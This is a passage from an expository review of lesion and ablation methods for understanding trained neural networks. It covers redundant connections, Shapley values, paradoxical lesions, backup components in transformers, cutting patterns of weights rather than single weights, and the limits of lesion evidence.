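Whether neuron 86 counts as a substitute depends on how much loss the experimenter accepts. When Mahdavi and colleagues limited the average loss to 0.05, the published circuit was the only one of its size they found that passed. With a limit of 0.10, the circuit with neuron 86 also passed. The circuit found also depends on the behaviour tested. They ran one search for a strong average rhythm and another for rhythmic activity in at least half the usual share of motor neurons. Together, the two solutions contained 11 distinct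 interneurons, only three of which appeared in both.

Neurons 277 and 617 were among those three and also appear in both the published circuit and the version with neuron 86. They are therefore more likely than 1167 to be necessary in the full model. Removing each one from the intact 4,604-neuron model would test this directly.

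## What if several connections can do the same job?

Connections in a trained network can substitute for each other, much as neuron 86 could largely replace neuron 1167 in the fly-walking model. An experimenter who cuts them one at a time may wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

### Two connections, three arrangements

Suppose two connections, A and B, carry a signal to the output. The behaviour score is 1 in the intact network and 0 with both connections cut. If either connection is enough on its own, cutting just one leaves the score at 1. If the behaviour needs both, cutting one lowers the score to 0, and cutting the other has no further effect. If each connection supplies half the score, cutting either one lowers it to 0.5.

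The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the credit between them. To calculate it, we remove the connections one at a time in some order, record how much the score falls when a given connection goes, and average the result over all possible orders. For $n$ connections,

$$\gamma_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the score when only the connections in $S$ remain, and $S_i(R)$ contains the connections still in place after connection $i$ goes in order $R$.

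If either connection is enough, removing A lowers performance by 0 when A is removed first and by 1 when it is removed second, so the average drop is ½. The average is also ½ if the behaviour needs both connections, because removing A then lowers performance by 1 when it is removed first and by 0 when it is removed second.

| Arrangement | Cost of cutting one | Cost of cutting both | Gain from restoring one after cutting both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
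|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| The behaviour needs both | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | +1 |
| Each supplies half | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

With two connections, the Shapley value of one is the average of the drop in performance from cutting it and the gain from restoring it when both are cut. This average doesn't show whether the network could lose that connection without harm. The interaction in the last column recovers that information. It is the pair's joint contribution minus the sum of what each connection contributes when the other is cut, and a negative value indicates redundancy.

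Redundant connections also split the credit for a behaviour. If any one of ten connections is enough to produce it, each has a Shapley value of only 0.1. A ranking by Shapley value could then place all ten below a connection that matters much less than the ten do together.

### Single and joint lesions in a game-playing network

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and joint lesions in a small recurrent network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had chosen the wiring and the weights. The network had 19 units and 51 connections. Twelve input units received a compressed version of two game frames, and six output units represented the possible actions. The network was a weak player, averaging 337 points compared with 1,652 for people. But random play averaged 148 and the same network with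 its weights shuffled averaged 129, so its score did depend on its weights.

They lesioned every unit and every connection one at a time. The 51 connections have about $2\times10^{15}$ combinations, too many to test, so they estimated the Shapley values of units and connections from about 70,000 combinations.

The most harmful single cut was to the self-connection of unit 0, the output unit for "no action". Yet removing unit 0 together with all 11 of its connections did no harm. Recordings of the network's activity showed that this was because input unit −4 excites unit 0, and the negative self-connection inhibits it.

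| Connections cut | Effect on unit 0 | Play |
|---|---|---|
| None | The self-connection suppresses it | Normal |
| 0→0 | Unit −4 drives it until "no action" wins too often | Badly impaired |
| −4→0 | It loses its main drive | Little changed |
| Both | It loses its main drive | Restored |

Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, because a second lesion restores function lost after the first. James Sprague described an example in cats in 1966.

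If we count the loss from cutting 0→0 alone as 1 and the other losses as 0, we can work out the Shapley values for this pair by averaging over the two orders of removal. Removing 0→0 causes a loss of 1 if it goes first and 0 if it goes second, so its value is ½. Removing −4→0 causes no loss if it goes first and recovers 1 if it goes second, so its value is −½. In the full network, Fakhar and Hilgetag likewise found the highest value for 0→0 and a large negative value for −4→0, although single lesions had given no sign that −4→0 could do harm.

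The single lesions that hurt play most also tended to change the correlations between units' activity most. This seemed to support the single-lesion results, but the changes in correlation had no relationship with the Shapley values. Both measures came from cutting one connection at a time, so neither could show what happened when two connections were cut together.

The Shapley values also need careful interpretation, because they ranked unit 0 as the most important unit even though the intact network played just as well without it. When parts are removed in random order, on average half of the others are already gone by the time a given part is removed, so its value mostly reflects its role in badly damaged networks. The explanation of how the two connections interact is stronger evidence than the ranking, but it comes from only one evolved network. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that evolution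 could simply have removed the troublesome input instead of adding a loop to cancel it.

### Backups that start when another route fails

Some redundant routes do nothing until another route fails. For example, two ReLU units, p and q, might both receive a steady input of 1, while p also inhibits q with a weight of −2. The output is the sum of the two units' activities. The table shows the activities once they have settled.

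| Connections cut | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| q→output | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p→output | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| p→output and p→q | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Cutting p→output alone stops the behaviour because p still silences q. Cutting p→q as well lets q become active and produce the behaviour instead. An experimenter who silenced unit p would therefore see the behaviour continue and could wrongly conclude that p had not contributed to it.

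The backup is also hard to find in the intact network. Unit q is silent, cutting its output connection changes nothing, and its gradient score is zero. A unit with no role in the behaviour could give the same results. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that scores measured one component at a time in an intact network can fail to distinguish dormant backups from irrelevant parts. Its method first removes the main set of components, then ranks the others by how much their ablation effects have grown. In the example, the effect of cutting q→output grows from 0 to 1 after p's two connections are cut.

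Gong and colleagues tested the method on transformers. It recovered a group of backup components that earlier research had documented in the task of working out who receives an object. The search finds backups for the set removed at the start, so removing a different set first could reveal different backups.

### Compensation with and without learning

Simulated brain circuits can compensate more continuously. *Optimal compensation for neuron loss* (Barrett, Denève and Machens, 2016) models networks that keep excitation and inhibition closely balanced. When some neurons die, the others lose the inhibition those neurons supplied and respond more strongly. This happens immediately, without any change to the connections, and works until the network can no longer balance excitation and inhibition. *Learning to represent signals spike by spike* describes a similar simulation that killed neurons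 responding to similar visual angles. Some of the surviving neurons immediately responded more strongly and to a wider range of angles, which partly filled the gap.

This kind of compensation can keep a lesion's effect from showing up in a coarse behaviour score. In *Recurrent neural circuits overcome partial inactivation by compensation and re-learning*, Bredenberg, Savin and Kiani (2024) inactivated parts of recurrent networks trained to make perceptual decisions. The effects were weaker in networks with a more distributed architecture, and varied considerably between tasks that the same network performed. They were also easier to detect in reaction times than in choices, since a damaged network may still reach the right answer but take longer. Bredenberg and colleagues therefore developed a Functional Integrity Index, which measures how far an inactivation has altered the network's computation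 and predicts how much it will disrupt behaviour.

Networks that could keep learning during the inactivation recovered quickly, often much faster than they had first learned the task. Good performance after this recovery does not show what the original network relied on, so experimenters should keep the weights fixed or score the first trials after the cut separately.

Animal experiments rarely allow this. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* reports the effects of suppressing activity in a brain area involved in visual decisions, in one hemisphere only. The animals became biased against choices on the opposite side, but the bias faded over a few hundred trials within a session and across sessions on different days. An average over all trials would understate the initial effect.

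Researchers can test whether a task requires certain connections by training new networks without them. The recurrent networks in *Nonlinear feedback modulation contributes to the optimization of flexible decision-making* judged visual motion and chose an eye movement, with feedback from the units that chose the movement to those that analysed the motion. Shuffling the feedback weights, which kept their total strength the same, significantly reduced accuracy. Yet 50 new networks trained without any feedback connections all exceeded 99% accuracy, so the task can be solved without feedback even though the original networks depended on it.

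### AND, OR and additive gates in transformers

Testing every pair of connections for redundancy is rarely practical. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues instead test each connection in two ways. The cutting test starts from a normal run and replaces one connection's signal with its value from an altered input. The restoring test starts from a run on the altered input and puts one connection's normal signal back. These tests correspond to the "cutting one" and "restoring one" columns in the first table.

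They describe the connections entering a component as one of three kinds of gate:

| Gate | When the component has its effect | Cutting test | Restoring test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Only if every connection is intact | Detects it | Misses it |
| OR | If at least one connection is intact | Misses it | Detects it |
| ADDER | In proportion to the number intact | Detects it | Detects it |

Most search methods use only the cutting test, so they tend to miss OR gates. A greedy search usually keeps one connection from each OR gate, and the order of the search determines which one. Gradient scoring finds none of these connections.

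Chen and colleagues checked the classification in GPT-2-small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two did about as much harm as removing one for AND gates, and much more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one did little harm. The OR result is weak support by itself, because a connection qualified as part of an OR gate partly by having little effect when cut.

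Using both tests in the search gives better evidence. Removing circuits found with both tests harmed the model more than removing circuits of the same size found with the cutting test alone. The results also varied less between runs. For circuits of 5,000 connections, adding the restoring test to one search method reduced the average number of connections that differed between two runs by about 510 to 690, depending on the task.

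OR gates mostly received connections from components with the same function, as we would expect of backups, whereas AND gates usually combined different functions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify XOR gates. It also has no category for a pair like 0→0 and −4→0, where one connection matters only because it cancels the other. The two searches must keep about the same number of connections, or some ADDER gates will look like AND or OR gates.

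To run the restoring test on a recurrent network, an experimenter could give the network a trial without a cue and feed one connection the signal it carried on a trial with a cue.

### Conditional collapse

Redundancy can make a component look important when an experimenter inserts its signal and unimportant when the experimenter removes it. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, explains this for networks that must apply one rule to some inputs and another rule to the rest. The ablations remove a few patterns from a component's weight matrix instead of individual weights. In the theory, the network chooses its rule by adding up contributions:

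$$s(x)=s_0(x)+\sum_i c_i(x)$$

The network applies rule A if the score $s(x)$ is positive and rule B if it is negative. Component $i$ contributes $c_i(x)$ to this score. If input $x_A$ calls for rule A and input $x_B$ calls for rule B, replacing the component's signal on $x_B$ with its signal from $x_A$ changes the score by $c_i(x_A)-c_i(x_B)$. Deleting the component changes the score by $-c_i(x_B)$. Either change can be large even when the other is small.

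Suppose three components each contribute 1 on $x_A$ and −0.5 on $x_B$, and $s_0$ is always 0.5. The scores are then 3.5 and −1, so the network picks the right rule for both inputs. Replacing one component's contribution on $x_B$ with its contribution on $x_A$ raises the score for $x_B$ to 0.5 and switches the rule. Deleting that component raises the score only to −0.5, so the rule stays the same. Deleting all three components gives both inputs a score of 0.5, and the network applies rule A to every input. Khemais calls this a conditional collapse.

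In an exact form of the collapse, both inputs get the average of their original scores. This requires that the deleted contributions average zero across the two inputs and that nothing else in the network distinguishes the inputs. Any two deletions that meet these conditions leave the network with the same rule.

Khemais tested the theory on small transformers that looked up a value from a key. A marker showed whether the key was in plain form or in a code that the network had to decode first. In one network, ablating a single attention head made it decode 93% of plain keys by mistake, while it still handled coded keys correctly. Ablating both that head and a neighbouring processing block made it read 97.7% of coded keys as plain. Enlarging a cut can therefore reverse an error instead of making it worse. The larger ablation had failed the first condition, because the contributions it deleted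 had an average far from zero.

The theory also assumes that deleting one component leaves the contributions of the others unchanged. Khemais measured how far 14 ablations departed from this assumption. The theory predicted the damaged network's answers well when the discrepancy was below 6.78 and poorly when it was above 9.95, with no cases in between. Khemais then fixed a cutoff on this basis and tested it on all 39 possible ablations of the chosen components, 25 of them new. Nine ablations broke the rule, including six of the new ones, and seven fell between 6.78 and 9.95.

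The theory still tended to predict the network's answers less often when the discrepancy was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over all 39 ablations and −0.85 over the new ones. The discrepancy can therefore help rank ablations by how much to trust the theory, but no particular value separates success from failure. The assumption is probably less accurate in a recurrent network, where deleting one contribution changes the state from which all the others are calculated at the next step.

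### Cutting every parallel route

A minimum cut severs every route from the source to the target, including those that are dormant in the intact network, so the remaining connections cannot restore the source's influence. The size of the loss measures the effect of cutting the whole set, not of cutting any one connection. In *Circuit Condensation*, for example, cutting a whole set often destroyed a behaviour even though few of its connections mattered when cut alone.

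Cutting several connections together reveals little about each one, as the worked example from the section on minimum cuts shows. Its minimum cut contains a→c, b→c and b→d, and each adds 1 to the output at step 3.

| Output required | Cut one | Cut two | Cut all three | Restore one after cutting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
| At least 2 | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
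| 3 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In every row, cutting all three connections makes the behaviour fail, and each connection has a Shapley value of one third. But each connection is necessary only in the last row. Calling all three necessary because the behaviour failed when they were cut together would overstate each one's importance in the other two rows.

A minimum cut can also include connections on paths that carry nothing, and the joint loss is just as large with them in the set. Cutting each connection alone and restoring each alone will not always identify them. When the output has to be at least 2, cutting a useful connection alone does no harm and restoring it alone does not help. The same is true of a useless connection, so the two can be told apart only by cutting two connections together.

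An experimenter who cuts three connections can test all eight combinations of restoring them. Cutting 40 gives about a trillion combinations, so the experimenter would have to restore random subsets and see which connections tend to bring the behaviour back.

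## Should one cut single weights or patterns of weights?

In some trained networks, every weight takes part in several computations, so cutting a few weights cannot disrupt one computation without disrupting others. Researchers can instead remove a connectivity mode, a pattern spread over many weights.

### One connection hidden in four weights

Take two linear units, which pass on their total input unchanged, with the recurrent weights

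$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.2\\ 0.6 & 0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

A pulse of size 1 arrives at one of the units, and the output is the average of their activities. This average settles at 0.75 if the pulse went to unit 1 and at 0.25 if it went to unit 2. The network therefore stores both the fact that a pulse came and which unit received it, but one can't see how from the four weights.

The network is easier to understand if we describe its state by the average $m=(h_1+h_2)/2$ and the half-difference $d=(h_1-h_2)/2$. The update rule then becomes

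$$m_t=m_{t-1}+0.4\,d_{t-1},\qquad d_t=0.2\,d_{t-1}$$

The average has a self-connection of 1, so it holds its value. The difference fades within a few steps, but before then it raises the average if unit 1 received the pulse and lowers it if unit 2 did. So the memory of which unit received the pulse depends on a single coupling, of strength 0.4, from the difference to the average.

In matrix form, the change of coordinates is

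$$T=Q^\top WQ=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.4\\ 0 & 0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of $Q$ are the two patterns, "both units equal" and "units opposite". They have length 1 and are at right angles, so we can convert back without losing anything. To cut the coupling, we set the 0.4 to zero, call the result $\tilde T$, and transform back:

$$\tilde W=Q\tilde TQ^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

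| What we cut | Output 50 steps after a pulse to unit 1 | Output 50 steps after a pulse to unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Any single weight | Below 0.02 | Below 0.02 |
| The coupling from difference to average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The self-connection of the average | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Cutting the coupling erases the memory of which unit received the pulse but not the memory that a pulse came. Cutting any single weight erases both memories.

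There are infinitely many ways to choose the patterns in $Q$, and the methods below differ mainly in how they choose them.

### Strong and weak modes in path integration

Singular value decomposition writes any weight matrix as a sum of modes:

$$W=\sum_k s_k\,u_k v_k^\top$$

Mode $k$ measures how strongly the current activity matches the pattern $v_k$, multiplies the result by the singular value $s_k$, and sends that amount of the pattern $u_k$ back to the units. The modes are numbered from strongest to weakest.

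The two-unit network has singular values of about 1.08 and 0.19. Removing the weaker mode makes the stored value grow by about 2.4% per step, so it more than triples in 50 steps. A weak mode can therefore matter a lot in a network that has to hold a value precisely.

Hawes and Nolan found something similar in their 512-unit track-running network, which estimates the agent's position by adding up its speed (path integration) when there is no cue. The first two singular values were on average 5.2 times the mean of the rest. Activity in these two modes closely followed the agent's location and carried almost no information about its speed, while later modes could carry much more speed information.

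The researchers rebuilt the recurrent matrix using only its strongest modes. At the speeds used in training, the agent got more than 75% of the rewards with five modes, although it stopped too often after the reward zone. It needed at least 224 modes to get more than 99%. The network's activity was much simpler than its connectivity, since 15 principal components of activity were enough to get more than 99% of the rewards.

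The weak modes mattered more at new speeds. When Hawes and Nolan halved the speeds, a network with 128 modes earned no rewards on trials without a cue, because the agent overshot the zone or did not stop at all. When they doubled the speeds, a network with eight modes seemed to earn more than it had at normal speeds, but networks with few modes made their first stop too early. Networks needed more than 128 modes to match the full network's accuracy. On trials with a cue, networks with few modes still did well at new speeds, so removing the weak modes had not broken the network altogether.

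To find out what the weak modes do, they moved the agent at a constant speed and then changed the speed for a single step. In the full network, activity in modes 1 and 2 gave the wrong location at first and the right one a step later. When they cut the network down to its two strongest modes just before the correction, the error remained. Keeping four modes reduced the error, but matching the full network took more than 224 modes. This experiment is more informative than the reward scores because it links the weak modes to a specific operation, correcting errors in the location estimate.

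Hawes and Nolan then rewrote the whole matrix in terms of the patterns $u_k$, set chosen entries to zero and transformed it back, as in the two-unit example.

| Couplings removed | Reward on trials without a cue |
|---|---|
| Self-connection of mode 1 or mode 2 | 0% |
| Self-connection of one of modes 4 to 10 | Unchanged |
| Inputs from later modes to mode 1 or mode 2 | Falls rapidly to 0% as more inputs are removed |
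| Inputs to later modes | Over 99% |

Modes 1 and 2 therefore need their own feedback to hold the location, and they need many weak inputs to keep it accurate. Both 0% results come from tests at half speed, where correction matters most, so the same cuts might do less harm at normal speeds.

A score of 0% could also mean that a cut had pushed the network into states it does not normally enter. To check for this in a related experiment, the researchers held the sixth principal component of activity at zero. Performance without a cue fell by 93%, although this component accounted for only 4.1% of the variance. The units' activity stayed within its normal range, and the network's states stayed in their usual region. By contrast, strengthening every recurrent weight by 10% drove the activity far outside that region and left only 12.8% of the reward. General disruption is therefore an unlikely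 explanation for the effect of holding the component at zero, but the cuts to modes would need their own check.

Weak modes also mattered in a second network, which had to find a reward in a two-dimensional maze. With 64 modes, it earned the maximum reward but completed fewer trials than the full network in the same time. The difference was greatest without a cue.

Weak modes are not always necessary, though. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) examines the weight changes made by fine-tuning in non-recurrent models. Dropping even the weakest 5% of singular components lowered performance on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. But on 20 smaller tasks, keeping only the strongest 5% gave about the same average accuracy as keeping them all.

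*Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) describes recurrent networks of 128 units that were limited to 8 to 32 modes throughout training. Their weights became concentrated in even fewer modes as they learned. Some continuous memory tasks may therefore need few modes, even if a network trained without a limit spreads its corrections over hundreds.

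### Cutting feed-forward couplings between patterns

The matrix $T$ in the two-unit example is a Schur form, which has only zeros below the diagonal. Each pattern can influence only itself and the patterns before it in the order. *Properties of networks with partially structured and partially random connectivity* (2013) therefore describes the entries above the diagonal as feed-forward weights between patterns. If all the weights are real numbers, two patterns that rotate into each other share a 2 × 2 block on the diagonal.

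Training can create these feed-forward couplings. *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019) describes networks whose starting matrices had none. The researchers measured the total strength of the couplings with

$$d(W)=\sqrt{\sum_{ij}W_{ij}^2-\sum_i|\lambda_i|^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $W$. The measure rose above zero in every network that learned its task. For the two-unit network, it is $\sqrt{1.2-1.04}=0.4$, which is exactly the size of the coupling.

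In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, Simon Dräger cut such couplings in a trained network of 72 tanh units. The network received eight symbols, each made of eight values of +1 or −1, and then had to keep repeating the sequence without further input. Accuracy was the share of correct signs over the next 128 symbols, so guessing would give 0.5.

Dräger ordered the patterns by the size of their eigenvalues. The 64 patterns with eigenvalues at least 90% as large as the largest formed a leading group, and the other eight formed a second. Dräger then removed the couplings within or between these groups and transformed the matrix back, but did not change the input or readout weights.

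| Couplings removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Among the eight other patterns | 1.00 |
| Within the leading group | 0.876 |
| From the other patterns to the leading group | 0.639 |
| All three sets | 0.624 |

The first cut may have been harmless partly because it removed so few couplings. Eight patterns have at most 28 feed-forward couplings among them, compared with 512 from these patterns to the leading group and up to 2,016 within the leading group. But number alone can't explain why removing the 512 did more harm than removing the couplings within the leading group. The strength of the couplings might explain the difference, and a matched random cut could test this.

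In a second network, the same cuts left accuracy at 1.00. A constraint during training had kept its feed-forward couplings close to zero, so the cuts removed almost nothing. The task can therefore be solved without these couplings, even though the first network depended on them.

Dräger also trained three networks of 64 units on each of three other tasks. The error in the next table is 0 for a perfect output and 1 for an output that always equals the average target.

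| Task | Error when intact | Increase after cutting couplings from other patterns to the leading group | Increase after cutting couplings among the other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering the latest pulse on each of three channels | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Producing a sine wave of a given frequency | 0.004 | 1.73 | 2.08 |
| Adding up whichever input the context makes relevant | 0.010 | 0.37 | 0.94 |

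The copying network could lose the couplings among the other patterns without harm, but these couplings were essential for producing sine waves and adding up inputs. Dräger therefore warns against treating any kind of coupling as generally safe to remove. The experiments covered only small networks and simple tasks. A cut may also be harmless only because these tasks use few patterns of activity and the cut happens to avoid them, which the experiments did not test.

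Another difficulty is that a matrix has more than one Schur form. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* points out that the patterns can be reordered. If we reverse the order in the two-unit network, the patterns become (1, −3) and (3, 1), scaled to length 1, and the coupling between them is still 0.4 in size. But cutting it now leaves outputs of 0.6 after a pulse to unit 1 and 0.2 after a pulse to unit 2, so the output still depends on which unit received the pulse. The effect of cutting a single coupling therefore depends on the order of the patterns. Cutting *all* the couplings from one group of patterns to another is safer, because the result doesn't depend on the order within each group.

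### Latent circuits: predicting what a cut will do

Singular value decomposition and the Schur form use only the weights, so their patterns may not correspond to anything in the task. In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) instead looked for a small circuit whose parts represent the task's variables.

They trained networks of 50 units to judge either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on an earlier cue. They then fitted a circuit of eight nodes to each network's activity and output. Two nodes represented the context, two the colours, two the directions of motion and two the choices. If $x$ is the activity of the nodes and $y$ that of the 50 units, the model assumes

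$$y=Qx,\qquad Q^\top WQ=w$$

where $w$ contains the connections between the nodes. Column $q_i$ of $Q$ is the pattern of activity across the 50 units that represents node $i$. The second equation holds only approximately in practice.

In one network, the fitted circuit explained 96% of the variance in activity. Each of its context nodes inhibited the nodes for the irrelevant feature, so colour had little influence when the network judged motion. The fit did not use the network's weights, but when Langdon and Engel calculated $Q^\top WQ$ from them, it had a correlation of 0.89 with the fitted connections.

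The method also translates a change in the small circuit into a change in the full network. Changing the connection from node $j$ to node $i$ by $\delta$ corresponds to

$$W\;\to\;W+\delta\,q_iq_j^\top$$

This is a rank-one change, meaning every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same row. The cut in the two-unit example has this form, with $\delta=-0.4$.

Langdon and Engel tested two predictions by weakening connections without removing them completely:

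| Connection weakened in the small circuit | Predicted effect, confirmed in the full network |
|---|---|
| From the motion-context node to the colour nodes | Colour influences choices when the network should judge motion |
| From the red node to the right-choice node | Fewer choices to the right when the network should judge colour |

These results are more persuasive than a general drop in accuracy, because the circuit predicted which errors would appear and on which trials.

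A simpler way to find patterns is with a linear decoder, which estimates a variable from a weighted sum of the units' activity. The decoder read the motion signal equally well whether or not motion was relevant, but adding activity along its pattern hardly changed the network's choices. Adding the same amount along the circuit's motion pattern clearly shifted them. A pattern that reads a variable well may therefore be a poor choice for a cut.

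Across 200 trained networks, the fitted circuits fell into three clusters. All three had the same kind of inhibition, but in two of them it was stronger for some stimuli than for others. An experimenter can compare networks through their small circuits even when their individual weights have little in common. The main limitation is that the researchers chose the eight nodes in advance, so the circuits could miss a computation that uses some other variable.

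### Operative dimensions

Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, chose patterns by how much their removal changes the network's next state. To remove a pattern $a$ of length 1 from the recurrent input, they used

$$\hat W=W-a\,a^\top W$$

If $r$ is the units' output at some moment, this shifts the next state by an amount proportional to $|a^\top Wr|$. The shift is largest when $a$ points in the direction of $Wr$, the recurrent input at that moment. Krause and colleagues found these directions at more than 100 states the network passed through during the task, then combined them into an ordered list. The operative dimensions are therefore the main patterns in the network's recurrent input during the task.

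They tested networks of 100 tanh units, 20 on each of two tasks. The table shows how many patterns were needed to match the original performance, which they defined as an error at most four times that of the full network. The figures for singular modes come from one example network per task.

| Task | Singular modes | Operative dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up whichever input the context makes relevant | 88 | 15 |
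| Producing a sine wave | 86 | 29 |

Adding singular modes did not always help. One network chose correctly on a certain kind of trial with 60 modes but incorrectly with 61. The extra mode had slightly changed the dynamics early in the trial, which sent the network towards the wrong answer.

Krause and colleagues also found operative dimensions separately for each context and each choice. Dimensions found in one context worked poorly in the other, but dimensions found for one choice worked fairly well for the other. The networks therefore seem to use different patterns of weights for the two contexts but much the same patterns for both choices. This structure was not apparent from the individual weights or units.

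They conclude that much of the matrix has essentially no role in the task, whereas Hawes and Nolan found hundreds of weak modes useful. Part of the difference may come from the choice of patterns. A direction that matters can be spread across many singular modes, so an experimenter may have to keep them all to preserve it.

Test conditions may also matter. Krause and colleagues took their states from the network's average path on ordinary trials, and the method did much worse when they used random states. A direction that corrects errors only at unfamiliar speeds would hardly show up on ordinary trials. To test this, an experimenter could find the operative dimensions of the track-running network at normal speeds, keep enough of them for full reward, and then halve the speeds.

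### Clearer functions, but no part to point to

Cutting patterns of weights can reveal separate functions where cutting units does not. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks and looked for a double dissociation between two of them. One task required responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other required choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They scored the separation with an index where 0 means no double dissociation.

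| What they silenced | Networks of tanh units | Networks of softplus units |
|---|---|---|
| Units, grouped by their activity in each task | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Patterns at right angles to one another | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Patterns at any angle | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The tanh networks had partly separate patterns of activity for the two tasks, but no separate modules of units. Saha and colleagues removed activity instead of changing weights, so the result doesn't identify the connections involved. They also trained the coordinates so that each set of patterns contained enough information for its own task. This makes a separation easier to find, although they tested the removals on new data.

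Langdon and Engel argue that in large networks, specific functions arise from patterns of connections, not from individual ones. In a small network, though, a single connection can have a specific function. In the small game-playing network, the self-connection 0→0 kept one action from winning too often.

A single weight is also a part of the network that an experimenter can remove. Cutting a pattern changes the network's weights without removing any part of it. In the two-unit example, cutting the coupling changed all four weights by 0.2 and made two of them stronger. In a network of 50 units, a rank-one change can alter all 2,500 recurrent weights and may turn an excitatory connection into an inhibitory one. An experimenter could not make such a change in a brain by severing connections.

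One pattern can also still influence another after every coupling between them is cut, unlike two units with every path between them cut. The activation function acts on units, so it can mix patterns that the weights keep apart. Suppose two ReLU units both hold 0.25, and we have cut the coupling from their difference to their average. An input of +0.75 to unit 1 and −0.75 to unit 2 changes only the difference. The units' totals are then 1 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into 1 and 0, so the average rises from 0.25 to 0.5 even though the coupling is zero. An experimenter should therefore run a separation test on the patterns themselves.

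The freedom to choose coordinates also makes chance findings more likely, so experimenters should compare pattern cuts with random cuts of the same total size too. For the change $\delta\,q_iq_j^\top$, they can do this by replacing $q_i$ and $q_j$ with random patterns of length 1. The separate test trials should include some with unfamiliar inputs, because weak modes may matter most there.

Once a pattern cut has a specific effect, the experimenter can look for actual connections that produce it. The weights with the largest entries in $q_iq_j^\top$ contribute most to the pattern, so the experimenter could change only those weights, by the same amounts as in the pattern cut, and see whether the same errors appear. If a few weights are enough, the experimenter can then test those connections with ordinary cuts. This would fail in the two-unit network, because all four weights contribute equally.

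## Does finding the critical connections explain how the network works?

Showing that a behaviour depends on certain connections does not by itself show that they explain it. There are three separate claims to prove, illustrated here with the three-unit network that stores whether a pulse has arrived.

| Claim | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| This network needs these connections | Without 2→2, the memory fades | The behaviour fails on new trials after the cut, and suffers much less from matched random cuts |
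| These connections carry out a stated algorithm | 2→2 stores the pulse by returning unit 2's activity to it at every step | The weights fit the algorithm, and altering the network produces the particular new behaviour that the algorithm predicts |
| Any network that does the task needs them | No network can store a pulse without a self-connection | Independently trained networks give the same result, and a search or proof rules out alternatives |

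The last example is false. Two units that excite each other with weight 1 can pass a pulse back and forth, so their total activity stays at 1 without a self-connection.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that ablating part of a network tests little of the algorithm the network uses. We can describe the ablation with a model that has only three variables: the input, the output, and whether the part is intact. This model has no intermediate steps, so it can't distinguish between two algorithms that both need the part.

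*A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* proposes a stricter test. Someone who understands a mechanism should be able to change its parts so that the system produces output B instead of output A. A cut that merely makes the behaviour fail doesn't pass this test, because many explanations predict failure.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience methods on a machine that engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. After each removal, they checked whether the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall still started.

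Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors stopped only one game when removed, so a researcher might conclude that the processor contains "Donkey Kong transistors".

Donkey Kong needs those transistors, but they do nothing specific to the game. They help carry out simple operations, such as adding numbers, that any program can use. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. For a satisfying explanation, they would want to know how each module's output depends on its input and how the modules work together. In an earlier parable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, damaging computers with a hammer shows that the video card is necessary for a picture, but not how the computer works.

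Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that trained networks are better than a microprocessor for testing these methods, because they share more basic properties with brains. Lindsay also considers it an advantage that nobody knows a trained network's algorithm in advance, since knowing the answer can bias an analysis towards it. Lindsay recommends that researchers instead use the analysis to form a hypothesis, then test it with a new experiment. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the microprocessor study had all the data it needed but no prior theory of which structures do which job. The two responses complement each other, because researchers need a theory to predict the result of a new experiment.

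### A recurrent network that plans its moves

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of an algorithm in a trained recurrent network. The network has about 1.29 million parameters and learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

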